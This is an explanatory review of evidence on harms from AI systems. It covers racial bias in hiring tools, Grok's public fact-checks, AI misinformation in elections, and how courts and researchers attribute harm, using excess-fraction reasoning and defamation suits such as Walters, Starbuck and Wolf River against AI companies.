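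When Bommasani and colleagues looked at each position separately, 10.6% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants and 5.3% against Asian applicants. These figures account for the false alarms that testing hundreds of positions produces. The positions showing adverse impact received about 26% of all applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) explains the discrepancy with the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose it recommends 80% of Black applicants and 60% of White applicants for the warehouse job, and 30% and 60% for the finance job. With 100 applicants from each group for each job, the pooled rates are 55% and 60%, and the ratio of 0.92 passes the test. In finance alone, the ratio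 is 0.5. A high recommendation rate for the warehouse job doesn't help a Black applicant turned down for the finance job, so the rates should be compared separately for each position.

Measuring repeated rejection requires a different unit of analysis, the applicant. Of people who applied for four positions, 10% were rejected for all four. If the decisions had been independent, each with the average rejection rate of 42%, about 3% would have been rejected for all four. Bommasani and colleagues attribute the excess to employers' reliance on one vendor. They note that an earlier study, which sent 83,000 invented applications to large US firms, found no such excess.

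That comparison is weaker than it looks because the earlier researchers designed their invented applicants to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ, so even independent employers would tend to reject the same weak ones. The fairest comparison would be with real applicants screened by separate vendors or human recruiters.

The records have gaps too. About 60% of applicants did not state their race, and the data include recommendations but not interviews or job offers. Bommasani and colleagues treat a missing recommendation as a rejection because positions received about 2,400 applications on average, too many for people to read. The results also don't show whether human screeners would have treated the groups more equally.

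The terms of access made the study possible. The vendor could not edit or veto the findings, but the researchers had to keep company information confidential and lost access at the end of 2025. The researchers also had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models, to see what would have happened if they had applied everywhere. Each of the 939 applicants with usable results was recommended by at least 52 models. Researchers could do the same with a language model that screens CVs if its vendor kept the applications, the instructions and the exact version of the model.

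### Asking Grok whether a post is true

Most chatbot conversations are private, but on X anyone can tag Grok under a post and get a public answer. For *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) collected 169,137 such exchanges from March to May 2025. Users asked for information in about 37% of them and asked Grok to verify a claim in 18%. The answers typically reached small audiences, so a wrong answer would usually mislead few people besides the person who asked.

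Bobek and colleagues also report that 77% of users asked Grok only once, which would limit any effects that build up with repeated use. Their sample probably exaggerates that share. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. These were 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots, which implies a total of about 22 million. In a sample of 169,137, a user who had asked Grok ten times would therefore usually appear only once, if at all.

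People also turn to Grok when reliable information is scarce. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes X users asking Grok about the conflict while AI-generated footage of fake strikes circulated.

On 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. In a later version of the study, with 188 posts, the figures were 57.9% and 59.3%. By this measure, Grok is not much less reliable than a single fact-checker, but the fact-checkers disagreed about a large share of the posts.

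In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) examined what people doubt by collecting 47,899 requests from January and February 2026 that contained phrases such as "is this true". Of the original posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% to be true. The researchers also had Perplexity judge a sample, and it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones.

If Grok's verdicts are roughly right, about half of the questioned posts were accurate, so a study that tracks only false posts would miss many cases in which a chatbot could mislead someone. Community Notes, X's system of corrections written by users, can't identify those accurate posts, because its rules prevent it from displaying notes that confirm a post. Only 3.3% of the questioned posts displayed a note of any kind.

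Some people tag Grok to mock a post, and researchers can't tell from a log whether those who asked sincerely believed the answer. Renault and colleagues therefore added an experiment with 1,592 Americans. Fact-checks by the models improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. When participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, their response depended on their party. Combining a log with an experiment covers both exposure and belief, although people may pay more attention to a fact-check in a survey than while scrolling through X.

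### AI-made falsehoods in elections

Before the 2024 elections, many commentators predicted a flood of AI-made misinformation. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, reviewed the evidence afterwards and concluded that large effects had not occurred. Older influences mattered far more, including politicians' willingness to lie. Meta reported in December 2024 that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated around that year's major elections.

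The pattern was similar in the Philippines before its 2025 midterms. Vera Files' *AI fakery rises, but cheapfakes still rule the race* reports that AI fakes had become more frequent, but simpler manipulations still dominated what fact-checkers flagged.

The share of fact-checked items made with AI is a rough guide to their influence. If 1% of false posts are AI-made but each gets 50 times as many views as each of the others, they account for about a third of the views. Fact-checkers also miss AI-written text that looks human, and they never see false answers in private chats. The low figures are good evidence that recognisable AI fakes did not dominate the 2024 campaigns, but they provide little information about chatbots.

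Most of the evidence on the 2026 US midterms concerns what AI produced and how many people used it. OECD's *AI Deepfakes Used to Mislead Voters in 2026 US Midterm Campaigns* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records that the National Republican Senatorial Committee misrepresented candidates with deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos. The entry states that such advertisements are eroding voters' trust, but an incident report can establish only that the videos exist. The audits of chatbots' election answers did not measure what voters did with those answers.

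### The dispute over scale

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that making false stories cheaper to produce changes little, because they were already abundant and free. The average internet user still reads very few of them. A small group of strongly partisan or distrustful people reads most of them and can already find as many as it wants. People's attention is also limited, so most new content goes unseen.

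They apply the same reasoning to quality. If 2 of every 100 news items that people read are false and AI makes false items twice as appealing, the share rises only to about 4%. For misinformation to overtake reliable news, its appeal would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news. The main expense in tailoring messages to each person is reaching people, and AI that writes text doesn't make that cheaper.

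One reply is that chatbots now answer questions directly. A voter who asks a chatbot for a registration deadline is already paying attention and wants the truth, so limited attention and low demand for falsehoods don't protect them from a wrong date. Simon and colleagues explicitly excluded such errors from their argument, though they saw no clear way for them to spread and seriously harm society. Simon and Altay list new ways of getting information as a separate concern. About 25% of American adults use chatbots daily, according to ISD, but far fewer use them for election information.

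The two positions are therefore partly about different things. The argument from demand is a strong reply to the fear that AI articles and fake videos will flood the internet, but it is much weaker for the ordinary questions people ask chatbots, where the harm depends on how often the chatbots are wrong and whether users notice.

Critics also object that short studies miss the slow effects of using the same slanted assistant for years. Simon and Altay answer with a field experiment in which 1.7 million voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements over eight months, with minimal effect. They add that repeating a claim doesn't make it more believable when people distrust the source.

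The second point can also support the critics. People know that advertisers want something from them, but many regard a chatbot as neutral, so results from advertising may not carry over. In a 2024 survey that Simon and Altay cite, only 27% of people trusted AI for political news, which would limit the effect for now. If that trust grows, repeated answers could become more influential.

A slow effect would be very hard to detect. If a slanted assistant moved opinions by 0.2 points a year on a 100-point scale, a one-year experiment with the usual 80% power would need about 245,000 people in each group, assuming a standard deviation of 25. A study of ordinary size would probably find nothing whether or not the drift existed. A before-and-after comparison wouldn't help, because a gradual change has no single date that separates before from after. A yearly shift of 0.2 points is small, but it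 could add up to 2 points over ten years if it didn't fade.

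## Attributing a harm to a model's bias

People who blame a model for a harm may mean that biased output can cause such a harm, that it causes a certain amount of harm in a population, or that it caused one particular loss. Each claim needs different evidence.

| Question | Evidence that answers it |
|---|---|
| Can this kind of bias cause this kind of harm? | A randomised experiment with a suitable control group |
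| How much harm does it cause in a population? | Usage surveys or logs, audits of ordinary output, and experiments that measure how large the effect is and how long it lasts |
| Did it cause this harm to this person? | Records of what the people involved saw and did, together with rates from experiments |

Wilson and colleagues showed that biased recommendations can change who gets a job interview. Their experiment can't show how many real applicants miss interviews for this reason, because that depends on how many employers use biased tools. It also can't show why a particular applicant never heard back.

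### The chance that bias changed one decision

Suppose reviewers favour White applicants in 50% of decisions without biased advice and in 90% with it, roughly the rates in the hiring experiment when the bias was severe. Of 100 decisions made with the advice, 90 favour White applicants. About 50 would have done so anyway, so the advice accounts for the other 40. The excess fraction expresses these 40 as a share of the 90:

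(p1 − p0) / p1 = (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.90 = 44%,

where p1 is the rate with the biased advice and p0 the rate without it. If someone picks one of the 90 decisions at random, the chance that the advice changed it is 44%. Civil courts usually ask whether something more likely than not caused the harm, which means a probability above 50%. Even a 40-point effect therefore doesn't show that bias more likely than not caused a given choice.

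The calculation assumes that the decisions made with and without the advice were otherwise alike, which random assignment ensures. It also assumes that the disputed decision resembles the ones in the study. A recruiter who accepts every recommendation without reading the CVs is easier to sway than the average participant, so 44% would be too low for that recruiter.

This calculation also assumes that the advice never pushes anyone the other way, but some reviewers might notice the bias and react against it. In the example, 10 of the 100 decisions went against the advice. If all 10 would have favoured White applicants without it, only 40 of the 90 decisions that followed the advice would have happened anyway, and the advice caused the other 50, or 56%. *Individual Causation with Biased Data* (2023) gives the general formula for both limits. Better data on the rates would not show where the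 true share lies between 44% and 56%, because nobody can observe the same decision both with and without the advice.

As *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) points out, when the excess fraction is below 50%, the rates can't establish that the probability that the bias caused the harm exceeds 50%, but they also don't prove that it is lower.

According to *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, courts also count something as a cause if it made the harm happen sooner. Suppose a false answer makes 100 customers leave a company in March who would all have left by December anyway. A researcher who compares customer numbers at the end of the year will calculate an excess fraction of zero, even though the company lost months of business from each of them because of the false answer.

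### Why the rate has to double

If biased output exactly doubles the rate of some outcome, half of the cases would have happened anyway, so the excess fraction is 50%. This fraction exceeds 50% only if the rate more than doubles. Courts therefore use a doubled risk as a rule of thumb in civil cases, according to *Causality and Association* (2007).

The threshold depends on the ratio of the two rates, so a large effect can fail it and a small one can pass:

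| Rate without biased output | Rate with it | Difference | Excess fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 40 points | 44% |
| 50% | 100% | 50 points | 50% |
| 1% | 3% | 2 points | 67% |
| 98% | 99% | 1 point | 1% |

When people already make a choice half the time, the rate of that choice can at most double, so the excess fraction cannot exceed 50%. A normally rare outcome, such as a customer suddenly accusing a company of fraud, can pass the threshold with an effect of 2 percentage points.

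The last row resembles hiring for a job with many applicants. A bias that raises the rejection rate from 98% to 99% halves people's chances of being hired, yet it accounts for only 1 in 99 rejections. Among 10,000 applicants, 100 lose a job they would otherwise have got, but no one can tell from the rates which of the 9,900 rejected applicants they are.

Evidence about a particular case can show whether the advice changed the decision, even when the rates cannot. If a log shows that a recruiter chose one applicant, saw the recommendation and then switched to another, the advice very probably caused the switch. The recruiter's account is weaker evidence, since most people who wrote with a biased assistant denied that it had influenced them.

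### Estimating the effect on a population

Researchers can roughly estimate the share of votes in an election that slanted chatbot answers change by multiplying four numbers: the share of voters who ask chatbots about the election, the share of the answers that are slanted, the share of readers whose choice a slanted answer changes, and the share of those changes that last until the vote.

The first number is the best established. AISI surveyed 2,499 UK adults around the 2024 general election and found that 32% of chatbot users had sought information directly relevant to their vote. That is 13% of all eligible voters, or 130,000 in every million. Sampling error alone makes the 13% uncertain by about 1.3 percentage points.

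The other three numbers are much less certain, so the table gives a low, a middle and a high value for each:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters who ask a chatbot, per million | 130,000 | 130,000 | 130,000 |
| Answers slanted towards one side | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Readers whose choice changes at once | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |
| Changes that last until the vote | 15% | 40% | 100% |
| Votes changed, per million voters | 5 | 208 | 6,500 |

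The shares of slanted answers are guesses, because audits use test questions instead of a sample of what voters ask. The immediate effect of 10% is close to the result for models that researchers told to argue for a side, and the effect of 2% is similar to the shift towards Biden after people talked to models that favoured him by default. The persistence values of 40% and 15% are about what remained of an opinion change after a month and after 5 to 10 months. The high value applies to people who ask on the day they vote.

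The highest estimate is more than 1,300 times the lowest. The true figure could even be zero, because the experiment with models that behaved naturally found no detectable effect. Better data on the immediate effect would narrow the range most, since its high value is 20 times its low value.

In a constituency of 70,000 voters, the middle estimate comes to about 15 votes and the high one to 455. If all 455 voters switched from one leading candidate to the other, the gap between them would change by 910 votes. If the slanted answers favoured each candidate equally often, the changes would roughly cancel out, although the same number of people would have changed their votes.

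Multiplying averages also assumes that the inputs are unrelated. If chatbots mostly slant their answers towards what each user already believes, many slanted answers reach people whose votes they can't change. If only a quarter of the slanted answers reached persuadable people, and the 2% applied only to those people, the middle estimate would fall from 208 to 52.

### Obstacles to tracing a harm

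In real cases, it is often unclear what someone saw and what would have happened otherwise.

A user might have seen the same claim elsewhere. Suppose a voter reads the same wrong registration deadline in a chatbot's answer and in a leaflet, and either alone would have made them miss the real one. Removing just one of the two would change nothing, so neither counts as a cause of the missed vote under a counterfactual test, although the two together clearly caused it.

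People also choose their chatbot and phrase their own questions. Someone who asks why a candidate is corrupt probably distrusted the candidate already, so a negative answer and a later vote against the candidate may reflect the user's opinion more than the model's influence.

It is hard to establish how many people received a false AI answer, because answers vary from one request to the next and companies keep changing their models. Bot Mutiny's *Keene v. Google* (2026) describes a suit by James Keene, an author and television producer. He alleges that Google's AI summaries falsely stated in May 2025, and again in June 2026, that he was serving a life sentence. A judge let part of the case proceed in September 2026, and Keene filed an amended complaint in October. A screenshot can prove that one person got such an answer, but not how many others did. Repeating the search now would not help,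 because the model behind the summaries may have changed.

AI companies' own logs are the best evidence of who saw which output. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google over 22 statements by its AI tools, including false accusations of sexual assault. He alleges that they reached 2,843,917 users, a figure he got from Google's AI. Google objects that Starbuck can't call its AI a habitual source of falsehoods and then rely on it for this number. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case on 24 July 2026. She accepted the figure only as a possibility, which is enough at this stage. A language model normally can't look up its conversations with other users, so it may well have invented the number.

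A chatbot's effects can spread from its users to other people. If 100 users who believe a false answer convince 20 other people, who convince 4 more, and so on at the same rate, about 125 people end up believing it. A population estimate that counts only chatbot users leaves out the other 25. Experiments can also understate the effect if people in the treatment group talk to people in the control group, because both groups then change and the difference between them shrinks.

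Finally, several parties can contribute to the same harm. For example, a website publishes a false claim, a developer trains a model that repeats it, an operator puts the model into a product, and a user acts on the answer. If the harm needed all four, removing any one would have prevented it, so each is fully a cause, and their shares of causation don't have to add up to 100%. No experiment can divide the blame among them, because that requires a legal or moral rule about what each should have done.

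### Rejected job applicants against Workday

Many of these obstacles appear in *Mobley v. Workday*, a US case about hiring software. Job applicants accuse Workday, whose tools help employers match and find candidates, of discriminating by race, sex, age and disability. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. A judge has also let claims under California law proceed because Workday is headquartered there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

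The plaintiffs now want to represent nationwide classes of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to reject these classes and break up the age group. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027, and the court has not yet decided whether the tools discriminated against anyone.

Workday argues first that most of the 15,000 haven't shown that its AI features scored them, and without that evidence there is no basis for asking how the features affected them. The company also stresses that many parties were involved, since two companies built the three disputed features, each employer decides whether to switch them on, and recruiters decide whom to reject.

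Software can influence a hiring decision even when a recruiter is involved, as Wilson and colleagues found. But they tested simulated recommendations, so their results can't show whether Workday's features were biased or how recruiters used them.

Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This comparison is weak evidence because people join such a suit after employers have turned them down. Their accounts contain few successful applications, so they can't be used to tell whether success was rarer where the features were on.

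A better study would take all applications to the same employers from before and after they switched a feature on, and compare how success rates changed for older and younger applicants. It would need data that the plaintiffs don't have. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the records they obtained don't contain it, and gave no opinion on causation. Researchers could perhaps estimate age from graduation dates on CVs, with some errors.

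### Lawsuits over false statements

Defamation suits concern false statements that damage someone's reputation. By June 2026, plaintiffs had filed nine defamation suits over AI output in US courts, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026).

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has unusually direct evidence of harm. Google's AI summaries allegedly said that the state's attorney general had sued the company, which never happened. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that the company noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024, and that former customers said they had backed out after searching on Google. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) quotes the complaint's account of one customer who ended a $150,000 contract in March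 2025, even though the chief executive had told them the claims were false.

If the customer confirms this, the contract is a strong example of a single harm with a known cause. The company's total loss is harder to establish because it requires an estimate of how much business the company would have lost anyway. The company put its damages for 2024 at $24.7 million and later estimated them at $110 million to $210 million. Suppose customers normally cancel 10% of contracts and cancelled 16% while the false statement was online. The excess fraction, meaning the share of cancellations above the usual rate, is then 6/16, or 37.5%. Because this is less than half, the rates alone would not show that the statement probably caused any particular cancellation, but they would still support a claim for the extra 6% of contracts lost.

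In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court. The ruling didn't address whether the summaries caused the losses.

Mark Walters had much weaker evidence when he sued OpenAI in Georgia. ChatGPT had invented an accusation against him in an answer to a journalist, but the journalist knew within 90 minutes that it was false (Eric Goldman's blog, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*). Walters also admitted under questioning that the answer had not damaged him (Loeb & Loeb, *Walters v. OpenAI LLC*, 2025). The court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) lists three independent grounds: a reader in the journalist's position could not have taken the answer as fact, Walters had not shown that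 OpenAI was at fault, and he had no damages to recover.

The harm from a partly true answer should be measured against the effect of an accurate answer, rather than no answer. Sergii Grybniak is suing Google and X over AI answers that, he says, wrongly reported that a court had found him responsible for fraud. The US financial regulator, the SEC, had accused him of fraud, but the court ruled against him only for failing to register a sale of crypto assets, and he settled the rest without admitting anything. An accurate summary would still have mentioned the accusation, which alone could have put off some business partners. The harm due to the error is only the additional damage from presenting an accusation as a ruling.

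According to Adams, Delaware law doesn't require Starbuck to prove that readers believed the statements, and for some kinds of accusation it doesn't require a plaintiff to prove specific losses. Google argues that the law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, applies instead and requires proof of damage. A win for Starbuck therefore wouldn't necessarily show how much harm the statements did.

On 28 May 2026, a Munich court issued a preliminary injunction that bars Google from repeating false claims about two publishing companies in its AI summaries, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. Google had argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check its answers. The court rejected this argument, noting that the sources cited in the summaries did not support the claims (*Google found responsible for AI-generated search results*). It treated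 the summaries as Google's own statements and held Google responsible without measuring any loss or dividing the blame between Google and the websites. Foo (2026), in *Google to challenge German ruling*, reports that Google will appeal.

### Incident databases and access to records

Few harms lead to lawsuits. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor cover more harms, mainly by gathering news reports. These collections can show that a kind of failure has happened at least once, and they give auditors examples to test. Several similar reports about one product may also point to a common cause.

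Incident databases can't show how often a failure happens, because they don't record how many people used a system without trouble. If a database lists 20 harmful chatbot answers one year and 40 the next, chatbots may have become worse, but people may also have used them twice as much, or journalists may have reported more of the cases. An entry also doesn't prove that the AI caused the harm, since editors usually rely on press accounts and can't inspect the system's logs.

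These databases also over-represent harms that people notice. A search summary that falsely says someone was convicted of murder is easy to recognise and report. An applicant who loses an interview because of a biased ranking may never learn that a ranking existed, and a voter whose opinion has shifted slightly has no distinct incident to report.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a way to request some of the missing records. Approved researchers can obtain internal data from online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, meaning that they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. They apply through a national regulator, and the project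 must concern risks to society in the EU, such as risks to elections. The company can ask the regulator to change a request if it doesn't have the data or if access would endanger security or trade secrets.

Google Search and X are on the Commission's list, so researchers can use the law to seek data on the AI summaries in search results and on Grok's public replies. A standalone chatbot is covered only if it qualifies as a platform or search engine and the Commission designates it. The rules generally do not cover hiring software sold to employers.

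Researchers can also ask volunteers for their chatbot conversations. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, which can include these conversations. Volunteers can then pass the copy on to a study. This works even if the company doesn't want to cooperate with the researchers, although volunteers may not be typical users.

To find out whether an answer changed a vote or a purchase, researchers would also have to link these records to users' later behaviour, with their consent, and compare those users with similar people who got a different answer. A company could make that comparison much stronger by randomly varying harmless features of its answers, such as the order of candidates in a list, and giving independent researchers the results.
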